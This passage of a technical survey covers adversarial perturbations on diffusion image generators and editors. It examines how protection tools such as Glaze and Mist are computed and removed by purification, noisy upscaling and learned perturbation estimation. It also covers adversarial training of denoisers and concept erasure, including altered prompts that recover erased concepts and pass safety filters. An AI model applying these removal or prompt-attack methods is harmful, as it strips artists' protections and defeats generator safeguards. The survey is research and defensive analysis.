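where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the clean picture, and μ′ and σ′ those for the perturbed one. If the means differ by 3 and the standard deviations by 4, the distance is 5.

The method uses Stable Diffusion's encoder to turn the picture into a latent, changes the latent with PGD-style steps, and turns it back into pixels with Stable Diffusion's decoder. The target model doesn't use this encoder, which serves only to keep the changes natural-looking. A second loss limits how far the picture's features in an ordinary image classifier may move, but the method doesn't limit the change to any single pixel.

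Shih and colleagues tested AtkPDM on models of churches, cats and faces, using 30 pictures for each. It damaged edits that started at step 500 more than PGD on the denoiser loss did, and it changed the protected pictures less visibly. They also attacked DeepFloyd IF. They concede that their protected pictures don't yet look as good as those made for latent models.

This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, because the attacks used different losses and different limits on the perturbation. Xue and Chen allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16/255, while Shih and colleagues allowed larger changes as long as they looked natural. DiffPure also held up much better against changes of up to 8/255 than against smooth changes with no per-pixel limit. The denoiser resists attacks on its standard loss, but attacks that use other losses can succeed. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the middle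 block hardly reacted to an attack on the denoiser loss, yet an attack aimed at that block's features can spoil the picture.

Yang and colleagues had partial success under a stricter limit of 8/255 on the usual scale (16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1). Their attack, AntiPure, targets a pixel-space diffusion model that cleans pictures before someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on them. It adds two terms to the denoiser loss. One increases fine detail in small patches of the denoised picture, and the other makes the denoiser's noise estimates similar at the correct time step and at a wrong one.

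On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, the fine-tuned model's pictures had an FID of 81.15 after cleaning, compared with 69.06 for the denoiser loss alone, so the extra loss terms strengthened the attack. Faces generated after AntiPure had an average similarity of 0.61 to the real person, compared with 0.69 for a model trained on untouched photographs. Part of that difference may come from the cleaning step, which the untouched photographs had not gone through. The cleaner adds only a little noise, so it changes the texture of a face but not its layout. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the cleaner can therefore make the generated pictures look worse but can't make the face unrecognisable or turn it into a different one.

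### Transformers and flow-matching editors

Many newer generators use a transformer instead of a UNet as the denoiser, but this change alone doesn't stop the attack. The FID of DiT, a transformer model, rose from 131 to 186 at 8/255. Stable Diffusion's FID rose more, but the images and starting values differed, so the two increases can't be compared directly.

Many current models also replace noise prediction with flow matching. The program mixes latent and noise along a straight line, z_s = (1 − s)z + sn, and the network learns the direction of that line, n − z, instead of the noise alone. The AdvDM loss needs only a small change to fit, since the attacker can raise the error in the estimated direction:

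$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,n}\big\|(n-z)-\hat v_\theta(z_s,s)\big\|^2$$

A bigger change is how recent editors take in the photograph. SDEdit adds noise to the photograph and denoises it, whereas FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit start from noise and keep the photograph as a separate reference. They divide the noise and the photograph into small patches, called tokens, and process them together with the words of the instruction.

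Abdel Magid and colleagues tested four losses on these two editors at 12/255. They used 20 portraits and 30 full-body pictures with 15 edits each, giving 750 edits per combination of loss and editor. Their flow-matching loss increases the model's error in reconstructing a clean edit when the perturbed photograph is the reference. The table shows how often the edits succeeded.

| Loss | FLUX, portraits | FLUX, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body |
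|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Encoder (PhotoGuard) | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Flow-matching error | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| Less attention to the photograph (DeContext) | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| More attention to the photograph (CaD) | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

The encoder loss hardly worked, while every loss that went through the transformer did better. This is nearly the reverse of what researchers found on Stable Diffusion. One likely reason is that the reference enters the network without added noise that could mask the perturbation. The encoders are also different, and a new encoder may distort less. The attacks also differed in visibility, despite having the same budget. On full-body pictures with FLUX, the LPIPS distance from the original was only 0.12 for the encoder attack, compared with 0.41 for the flow-matching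 loss. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The last two losses use attention, which sets how much each token of the new picture draws on every other token. These shares add up to one, so if a token draws 30% on the instruction, 50% on the new picture and 20% on the photograph, raising the last share to 90% leaves only 10% for the other two. CaD pushes the photograph's share m towards one by minimising the average of (1 − m)² in the first few blocks of the network. The editor then tends to reproduce the photograph instead of following the instruction, but the copies are poor. On full-body pictures with FLUX, the average face similarity to the original was 0.27, whereas a faithful copy would score close to one.

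Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that reducing attention to the photograph is often the wrong approach. On the same early blocks, reducing attention left edit success at 80.7%, while increasing it lowered success to 5.1%. But DeContext, which also reduces attention to the photograph, lowered success on the same pictures to 24.9%, so the choice of blocks must matter as well as whether attention is reduced or increased.

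Xue and Chen's results may not hold for all pixel-space models, because in their tests the perturbed picture was always covered in noise before the denoiser processed it. A newer pixel-space editor that takes the photograph as a reference without adding noise to it would not have this protection, and might be vulnerable even without an encoder.

### Transfer between architectures

The attacks on FLUX and FIBO were all white-box, and each perturbation was made for the editor that then processed it, so they don't show what happens when someone uses a different generator. Xue and Chen say that perturbations transfer well between latent models, and that this is why one latent model can't clean pictures protected against another. But the latent models in their study are closely related. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same encoder, and DiT takes its encoder from Stable Diffusion. A perturbation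 that works by distorting the latent should transfer easily between these models, and less easily to a generator with a different encoder.

Shih and colleagues report that perturbations computed on their church model worked almost as well on a bedroom model. Both models have the same design and differ mainly in their training pictures, so this is also transfer between closely related models.

Transfer between families of generator is harder. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, show examples in which perturbations made for a diffusion model fail against a GAN (an older kind of generator that makes a picture in a single pass), and vice versa. They attribute this to the two models' gradients, which are nearly at right angles in pixel space, and argue that the gradients interfere destructively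 when an attacker adds them. However, gradients at right angles don't cancel, because a small step along one barely changes the other model's loss. The more likely problem is therefore that both attacks have to share one perturbation budget.

Their method, ATFS, pulls the features of every target model towards those of one chosen picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_k w_k\,\big\|\Phi_k(x+\delta)-\Phi_k(x_{\text{target}})\big\|_2^2$$

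Here Φ_k computes the features of model k, and w_k is its weight. For Stable Diffusion, Φ_k is the encoder, so this term is PhotoGuard's encoder loss. Zhang and colleagues report strong protection against a diffusion model and a GAN together, even at 2/255. But to cover another model, the attacker has to add that model's feature extractor, so the method protects against several known generators at once rather than transferring to an unknown one. Its diffusion term may also do little against editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, where the encoder loss failed even with full access.

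Researchers have begun to design attacks for the newer models. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) lists DeContext and Flux-Guard, which protects faces in FLUX-style editing by steering the path from noise to picture. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train a network that produces perturbations. Because the network is trained only once, the training could include several surrogates with different designs. Using them all again for every picture would take too much computation. The paper describes transfer of these perturbations to newer generators as an open question.

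## Protecting pictures with perturbations, and removing the protection

Most people who perturb pictures to disrupt a generator are trying to protect their own artwork or photographs of themselves. The perturbation has to survive any processing by someone else and then work on a generator the owner may never see. Since 2023 researchers have repeatedly removed the best-known protections, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether imperfect protection is worth having.

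### What each tool optimises

Researchers at the University of Chicago built Glaze to stop models from learning an artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, argued that earlier protections wasted their budget on changing every feature of a picture, including its objects and layout, when an artist only needs to disguise the style. Since nobody can define style mathematically, Glaze works from an example. A generator first repaints the artwork x in a clearly different style T, which gives a picture Ω(x, T) with much the same content. Glaze then searches for a perturbation δ that makes the features of the original resemble those of the repainted version:

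$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here Φ is a feature extractor, such as the encoder of Stable Diffusion. The first term is PhotoGuard's encoder loss with a separate target for each picture. Because the two pictures share their content, most of the difference between their features comes from style. The second term is zero as long as the visible change, measured by LPIPS, stays below the limit p, usually 0.05. A model fine-tuned on many such pictures should produce images in something like style T, or in an incoherent blend of T and the original style.

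Mist also protects artworks. It combines the encoder loss with AdvDM's denoiser loss, and its target is a fixed textured pattern instead of a repainted copy of the artwork.

Anti-DreamBooth protects people from someone who fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of them. It raises the denoiser's error, as AdvDM does, but for a model that has already learned from the perturbed photographs:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\big\|n-\hat n_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,y)\big\|^2,\qquad \theta^*=\text{weights after fine-tuning on } x+\delta$$

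The weights θ* depend on the perturbation δ, so an exact solution would need a complete fine-tuning run for every change to δ. The program instead alternates between a few steps of training a surrogate model and a few steps of updating δ.

DiffusionGuard protects photographs against inpainting, in which someone masks part of a picture and has the generator fill it in, for example to keep a person's face and replace everything around it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffusionGuard as an attack on the early denoising steps. The owner can't know which mask someone will draw, so DiffusionGuard varies the mask while computing the perturbation, much as expectation over transformation varies the camera angle.

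### Glaze in its developers' tests

Shan and colleagues had artists judge the results, because automatic measures don't capture style well. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures by 13 artists, four of them living, and showed the imitations to other artists next to original works. These artists rated the protection successful 93.3% of the time with Glaze and 4.6% of the time without it. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed said they would post pictures with this amount of perturbation on their own websites.

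The protection also seemed to hold under harder conditions. When the artist had protected only a quarter of the pictures used for training, 87.2% of ratings called it successful. The figure was above 90% when Glaze used a different feature extractor from the forger's model. It was above 85% when Shan and colleagues added noise to the protected pictures or compressed them, and then tried to restore the lost quality.

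However, the artists also counted Glaze as successful if the imitation was simply a bad picture. So the last result shows that these repairs produced poor imitations, but a better repair might remove the perturbation.

### Why the owner is at a disadvantage

The owner of a classifier can respond to a new attack by retraining the classifier, and later adversarial images then have to fool the new version. An artist who updates a protection tool can protect only pictures published afterwards, because a forger can still train a model on old copies that have already been downloaded. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, consider this disadvantage inherent.

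Failed transfer also has worse consequences for image protection than for attacks on classifiers. An adversarial image that doesn't fool one classifier still contains the perturbation and may fool another model. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, a generator that the perturbation doesn't affect can redraw the protected picture without it. Any editor, including the one the owner had guarded against, can then alter the copy.

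The other side therefore needs only one method that works. If each of k methods removes the protection with probability q, independently of the rest, the protection survives them all with probability

$$(1-q)^k$$

If each removal method has a probability q = 0.3 of succeeding, independently of the others, a picture's protection has a 17% chance of surviving k = 5 methods. The true chance is probably higher, because a perturbation that resists one method tends to resist similar ones. But the forger can look at each result and keep the best, and the owner never learns which methods anyone tried.

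Protection can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an encoder trained to be less sensitive to small changes, and evaluates how well it neutralises PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze. If developers adopt such encoders to make their models more reliable, older protections may stop working.

### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's reply

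The first method designed to remove these protections was *IMPRESS* (2023). A perturbation that people can't see in a protected picture often becomes visible after a latent model encodes and decodes the picture. IMPRESS adjusts the picture until it comes through this process almost unchanged, as a clean picture would. The result may not be the original, since many other pictures would pass the same test.

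Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), the team behind Glaze, tested IMPRESS with its developers' code. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, they objected that the original evaluation concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. When they tested IMPRESS on two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations contained many artefacts. It also did badly on smooth, realistic painting, and it blurred pictures that had no protection.

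They also rejected measuring success by whether an image classifier assigned the imitation to the correct genre, since a very poor cubist picture still counts as cubist. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to part of the first Glaze evaluation, which used a similar measure alongside the artists' ratings. The reply relies on sample pictures from a handful of artists.

Later measurements partly support the Glaze team. Zhao and colleagues applied IMPRESS to pictures protected by six other methods, then edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For five of the six, the results differed more from edits of clean pictures than when the protection was left in place.

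### The user study

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against simpler methods, most of which used tools that predated the protections. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each. For each of ten prompts, they compared the fine-tuned model's picture with one from a model trained on unprotected works. Five paid online workers judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. People should prefer the imitation made from protected pictures 50% of the time if the protection has no effect, and almost never if it works perfectly.

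Glaze did worse than expected even when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred imitations made from protected pictures to those made from unprotected ones in 30% of comparisons. Based on the original Glaze evaluation, the figure should have been at most 10%. Imitation had failed for 4% of unprotected pictures and succeeded for 6% of protected ones, and an imitation made from protected pictures should win only in one of those cases. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in how they fine-tuned the model. A forger could benefit from such differences without knowing that the pictures were protected.

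The most effective method, noisy upscaling, covers the perturbation with random noise and has a generator restore the lost detail. For each of the three tools, it raised the median preference among the ten artists to 40% or more. Hönig and colleagues call the results indistinguishable on average from imitations of unprotected art, which is a slight overstatement, since 50% would mean no preference. When raters could pick the best of four methods for each prompt, the imitations beat those from unprotected art for every tool. Part of this advantage comes from choosing among four attempts instead of one, but a forger can also make several attempts.

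The results answer one of the Glaze team's objections to IMPRESS, since noisy upscaling did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). Protection varied a lot between artists, and it looked strongest for those whose style the model couldn't imitate well even from clean pictures. The study's main limits are that it covered few artists and used raters without artistic training. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might discredit the tools. Hönig and colleagues reply that the raters resemble the people who might buy an imitation, which is a reasonable point if the harm is lost sales.

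The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 in response. It argued that the method removes Glaze only by also discarding the artist's own detail, which degrades faces and textured or high-contrast art. Its first tests used its own implementation of the method, and it later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

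The project had found IMPRESS weakest on smooth art with flat colours, but it says noisy upscaling works best on that kind of art. A forger can choose the method that suits the picture, so a style that resists one method isn't necessarily safe.

### Cleaning with a different generator

A generator without an encoder can clean pictures protected against one that has an encoder. Xue and Chen's PDM-Pure does this using the same method as DiffPure, with a strong pixel-space model. The FID between edits and clean pictures was 166 for unprotected pictures and 297 for pictures protected with AdvDM. After PDM-Pure it was 161, so the protection no longer had a measurable effect. It was still 296 after JPEG compression and 300 after cleaning with a latent diffusion model.

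Latent models can also clean these pictures, although the last figure seems to suggest that only pixel-space models can. Hönig and colleagues had some success with a latent model from a later generation, and Zhao and colleagues had much more. Success seems to depend on whether the perturbation also affects the cleaning model. A pixel-space model avoids this because it has no encoder, and a latent model can avoid it if its encoder and denoiser differ enough from those the owner used as a surrogate.

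Zhao and colleagues tested this on 2,100 inpainting tasks with portraits, objects and animals. They computed six protections on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and cleaned the pictures in two ways. VAE-Trans only replaces the encoder with a retrained version. EditorClean redraws the picture using a generator with a different architecture, a transformer. Neither was trained on protected pictures.

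The table compares edits of the protected pictures with edits of the clean originals. PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely the pixels match. An increase of 3 decibels means half the average squared difference, and an increase of 6 means a quarter.

| Protection | FID, protected | FID after VAE-Trans | FID after EditorClean | PSNR, protected | PSNR after EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 15.7 | 18.5 |
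| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 27.9 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 33.6 | 29.9 | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 30.6 | 22.2 | 16.0 | 19.1 |

EditorClean raised PSNR by about 3 to 6 decibels and cut FID by roughly 50% to 70%. VAE-Trans lowered FID for every protection, and it did as well as EditorClean against PhotoGuard, which attacks only the encoder. This fits the earlier evidence that perturbations against Stable Diffusion work largely through one particular encoder.

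Edits of the cleaned pictures still differed from edits of unprotected pictures. For comparison, edits of unprotected pictures that had only been JPEG-compressed had a PSNR of 22.2 and an FID of 14.4. But an edit can differ from the reference without being worse. On ImageReward, a score trained on people's preferences, edits after EditorClean scored between 0.015 and 0.129, compared with 0.104 for edits of the compressed unprotected pictures. Before cleaning, DiffusionGuard's protection had lowered the score to −0.455. ImageReward doesn't measure whether the person in the edit still looks the same, though, and the study had no human raters.

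These protections were removed even though they changed the pictures a lot. The protected pictures differed from the originals by an LPIPS distance of between 0.26 and 0.46, far above the limit of 0.05 that Glaze uses. The comparison is rough because researchers can calculate LPIPS with different networks, but few artists would probably accept changes this large.

Without cleaning, the perturbations damaged edits by Stable Diffusion 2.0 nearly as much as those by version 1.5, with FIDs between 41 and 68. Switching to a closely related model may therefore not be enough to avoid the protection. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that perturbations transfer badly, but their figures show this mainly for generators with a different design.

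General-purpose image editors can now remove these protections too. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-editing models, without further training, in eight case studies covering style protection, watermarks and protection against face manipulation. The general models did better than specialised removal methods in the four cases where there was one to compare. Each result is the best from several text instructions, so it somewhat overstates how well the models perform. More capable models were generally better at removal, so protections may become weaker as image editors improve, even if nobody works on removing them.

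### Learning what a tool adds

When a protection tool is widely available, anyone can run it on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals to learn how to remove the protection. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) trains a network on such examples to estimate the perturbation in a picture. If the estimate looks like a real perturbation, LightShed marks the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate.

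LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade, a related tool that poisons training data, and never flagged a clean picture. Foerster and colleagues report that it also works against Glaze, but these rates don't show how reliably it detects Glaze. In the original Glaze study, a general method for spotting unusual pictures found fewer than 53% of the protected ones, but it hadn't been trained on examples of Glaze's output.

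*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the regularity of the perturbations. They are less random than the pictures they change and occupy only a small part of the space of possible perturbations, so a network can learn what they look like. The Glaze team had kept its code private to make such attacks harder, but LightShed needs only Glaze's output. A similar earlier method, *GLEAN* (2024), was trained on pictures from Glaze 2.1, the version released in response to noisy upscaling, and its developers called the results promising.

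### Protections designed to survive

The obvious response is to include the cleaning step when computing the perturbation, as attackers of DiffPure did. AntiPure (Yang et al., September 2025), which attacks a pixel-space cleaner, does this with the partial success described earlier. It also assumes a particular kind of cleaner, but the picture's owner cannot control which one someone uses.

Other attempts have failed. *IMPRESS* added its own test to existing protections and found it difficult to produce perturbations that were both effective and hard to see. Pleimling and colleagues built their cleaning model into two protections, and it still removed the new perturbations. In both studies, the same people designed the removal method and the protection against it, so someone who concentrated on protection might do better.

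Pleimling and colleagues suggest using smooth, low-frequency changes. This fits the attacks on DiffPure, where smooth changes survived the added noise much better than scattered ones. VINE, a watermark that uses low frequencies, resisted their cleaning models relatively well, but cropping a barely noticeable strip from the edges destroyed it. Smooth changes may also be hard to hide in a painting with large areas of even colour.

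*GuardDoor* (2025) instead relies on the company that provides the generator. The company retrains its encoder to react to a hidden trigger, and the owner has the trigger added to a picture before publishing it. When someone tries to edit the picture with that generator, the output is meaningless. Because the company trains the model to recognise the trigger, the trigger can survive compression and noise better than an ordinary perturbation, which depends on an accidental weakness. The company can also update its model after the picture is published to respond to new ways of removing the protection. But GuardDoor doesn't work against generators whose providers don't take part. People who can download a model can also choose an older version without the protection, so the scheme suits online services better than open models.

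### What the developers promise

Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, warned in 2023 that a future method might defeat it and leave already protected art vulnerable. They described it as a first step while artists wait for laws and regulation. The Glaze Project repeats this on its website. It adds that Glaze is meant to protect against someone fine-tuning a model on an individual artist's work, and that it has little or no effect when the base model has already learned the style, as with Van Gogh or popular kinds of anime.

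Other statements on the same page are harder to defend. The page tells artists that compressing, smoothing or adding noise to a picture doesn't break Glaze, but the noisy upscaling attack starts by adding noise. In July 2026 the page still listed only two known attacks, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, although LightShed had appeared a year earlier.

The focus on fine-tuning has also become less adequate. When Glaze 2 came out, Ben Zhao, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that it concentrated on Stable Diffusion because people had no easy way to imitate an artist with closed systems such as DALL-E 3. In March 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT image model that could imitate the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli on request. According to the University of Cambridge, OpenAI then announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. For a closed system, such a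 rule may help an artist more than a perturbation does.

The Glaze Project defends imperfect protection by comparing it to antivirus programs and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison works for new pictures, which artists can protect with the latest version of the tool, but not for published ones. An antivirus update protects the computer it runs on, whereas treating a picture again does not change the old copies.

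Making imitation harder is still a reasonable aim, but the extra work for forgers appears small. According to Shan and colleagues, a forger needs about 20 pictures. EditorClean could clean that many in about 20 minutes on one graphics card, at about a minute each, while Glaze needs more than a minute to protect each picture on a comparable processor. The main obstacles are therefore knowing that a picture is protected and having the skill to clean it, and general-purpose editors are making the skill less important. Some forgers won't bother to clean the pictures. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze did make imitations worse in such cases, though by less than its developers had claimed.

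Whether this protection helps an artist depends on what they would do without it. In the 2023 survey, over 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or remove pictures because of imitation. An artist who has to show work to find customers loses a little picture quality by using weak protection, and may deter a careless forger. But Hönig and colleagues warn that an artist who trusts the tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept back, and end up worse off than without it.

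Protection may also have some legal value even if it is easy to remove. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Shan and colleagues suggest that using Glaze probably counts as a clear refusal to let others train on a picture. They leave open whether removing the protection would break the law.

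## Adversarial training and certification applied to generators

Artists want a generator to be sensitive to their perturbations, but its developers want it to be less sensitive, so that it copes with flawed training data and misspelt prompts and remains unable to draw things they have removed from it. Adversarial training and certification, the two strongest defences for classifiers, both aim to keep the output the same when the input changes slightly, which is often the wrong aim for a generator.

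### Why a denoiser has to follow its input

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 at a step where the forward process weights the picture by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. If the noise is 0.5, the denoiser receives 0.46 and should predict noise of 0.5. If an attacker raises the noise by 0.1, the denoiser receives 0.52 and should predict 0.6, which recovers the original pixel value of 0.2. A denoiser that has learned to ignore the change still predicts 0.5, so the recovered pixel value is 0.275 and the attacker's change remains in the picture.

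In *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) say that a classifier should be invariant, meaning its output stays the same under a perturbation, while a denoiser should be equivariant, meaning its output shifts with the perturbation. In the conference version of the paper, *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026), they report that a CIFAR-10 model trained for invariance produced images with an FID of 356.9, compared with 7.2 after ordinary training.

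Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, also adapt the min-max objective. They replace the loss for a fixed label with one that depends only on the perturbed input, so the target can change with the input. They aim to improve image quality rather than defend against attacks. During training, a denoiser receives correctly noised images, but during sampling it receives its own earlier output, which contains errors. Training on slightly wrong inputs prepares it for those errors.

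### The training objective and its results

Briglia and colleagues keep the ordinary loss and add a second term, much as TRADES does for classifiers. If x′_t is the noisy image x_t with n + δ in place of the noise n, the loss is

$$\big\|n-\hat n_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|\hat n_\theta(x'_t,t)-\big[\hat n_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\big]\big\|^2$$

The second term is zero when the estimate moves by exactly δ. To find δ, the program starts from a random perturbation and takes one FGSM step that changes the denoiser's output as much as possible. The limit on δ is large at noisy steps and shrinks as the picture becomes clearer. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as usual, but generation time doesn't increase.

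In the tests, 90% of the images in each training set had added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. The method received no information about which images were noisy or how strong the noise was. The table gives the FID against clean images.

| Training images | Added noise σ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 7.2 | 28.68 |
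| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA (faces) | None | 3.49 | 19.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 |
| LSUN Bedroom | None | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

Adversarial training helps in every case when the training data is noisy, but with clean data it makes FID four to six times as high. Briglia and colleagues describe this increase as slight. Their sample pictures show smoother backgrounds and less fine detail, probably because the objective treats any small variation as noise to remove, even when it belongs to the picture. On all three datasets, the adversarially trained model scored better when trained on noisy images than on clean ones.

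A version that needs less compute uses random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, its FID of 68.04 at σ = 0.2 was better than ordinary training's, but at σ = 0.1 its FID was 79.21, worse than ordinary training's 58.05.

Adversarial training also made the model less dependent on long sampling. With 300 denoising steps instead of 1,000, its FID on clean CIFAR-10 was 37.89, compared with 224.38 for the ordinary model. The adversarially trained model also produced fewer near-copies of training images, though some of that may reflect the loss of detail.

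To test resistance to attack, Briglia and colleagues perturbed the partly denoised image during sampling. They attacked 500 of the 1,000 steps, using PGD with gradients averaged over five noise samples. The ordinary model's FID rose to 132.7 and the adversarially trained model's to 61.2. The attack isn't realistic, because anyone who can alter the image during sampling already controls the computer, and they describe it mainly as a way to study the model's sensitivity. The test doesn't show how the model would handle a perturbed photograph in an editing tool. The experiments also used small pixel-space models, so they don't show whether the training method would work on a large latent generator.

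### Misspelt prompts

Text-to-image models also take a prompt, and small changes to it can spoil the result too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cite work in which adding five random characters to a prompt substantially changed the picture. They found that few researchers had tried to fix this.

Many generators process the prompt with the text encoder from CLIP, the pair of networks that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tuned this encoder with the objective that *Robust CLIP* had used for images. The new encoder f has to give an altered sentence S′ nearly the same embedding as the original encoder f₀ gives the unaltered sentence S:

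$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max_{S'}\big\|f_\theta(S')-f_0(S)\big\|_2^2\Big],\qquad d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k$$

The Levenshtein distance d_Lev takes the place of the perturbation budget. It is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other. Text cannot be changed in small gradient steps, so the training program, LEAF, tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where the space moves the embedding most, and then tries 50 random characters there.

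Invariance is the right goal here as long as the meaning stays the same. Changing one letter turns "cat" into "car", and the generator should draw a car. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded changes that create a new English word. Training without this rule also made the encoder worse at ordinary tasks. Paired with a robust image encoder, it classified 65.5% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, down from 74.7% before the text training.

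The main test of LEAF's robustness was sorting news articles into topics with CLIP. When an attacker could change one character, LEAF training raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3%. An encoder trained on single-character changes also did better than the alternatives when the attacker could change up to five. LEAF took about 3 seconds to attack a batch of 128 sentences, while the fastest version of an earlier method took 15 seconds and gave almost the same robustness after training.

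Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, the encoder can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without further training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it produced better images when the prompt contained altered characters. News classification measures this improvement only indirectly, because image generation depends on more information in the embedding than the topic.

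### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure retrains a finished generator so that it no longer produces something, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a particular kind of object. A widely used method, ESD, reverses classifier-free guidance. Guidance pushes the noise estimate towards the caption, while ESD trains the new model to give, for the unwanted concept c, an estimate that the original model n̂₀ would place on the opposite side:

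$$\hat n_\theta(x_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\hat n_0(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\hat n_0(x_t,t,c)-\hat n_0(x_t,t)\big]$$

If the unconditional estimate for some value is 0.5, the estimate for c is 0.7 and η is 1, the new target is 0.3.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* how altered prompts have recovered erased concepts and passed safety filters. Their method, AdvUnlearn, adds adversarial training to ESD. Each round searches for an altered prompt that brings the concept back in the current model, then trains the model to erase the concept under that prompt as well.

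This alone damaged the model's other pictures, so they added a term that keeps its noise estimates close to the original model's on 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of [object]". They also trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which ESD normally changes, because AdvUnlearn worked much better there. The table gives results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the share of test prompts for which an attack not used in training recovered the concept, and FID measures the quality of unrelated pictures.

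| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with plain adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The trade-off between resisting the attack and preserving unrelated images resembles the one between robust and clean accuracy in classifiers. ESD applied to the text encoder resisted the attack best but ruined unrelated images. AdvUnlearn kept the FID within three points of the original model's, but its images matched their prompts slightly less well (a CLIP score of 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original).

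Narrower concepts were easier to erase. Attack success fell from 36% with ESD to 2% with AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh's style, and from 60% to 6% for churches. AdvUnlearn's FID was 16.96 for Van Gogh's style and 18.06 for churches. The church test used only 50 prompts, so 6% is three successful attacks.

The defence held up less well against a stronger attack, which optimises the prompt's internal representation instead of its words and so requires access to the model. This attack succeeded in 39.44% of cases for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 36% for churches. That matters little for an online service that accepts only typed prompts, but more for a model that anyone can download. A user who downloads the model can also undo the erasure by restoring the original text encoder, since the denoiser hasn't changed.

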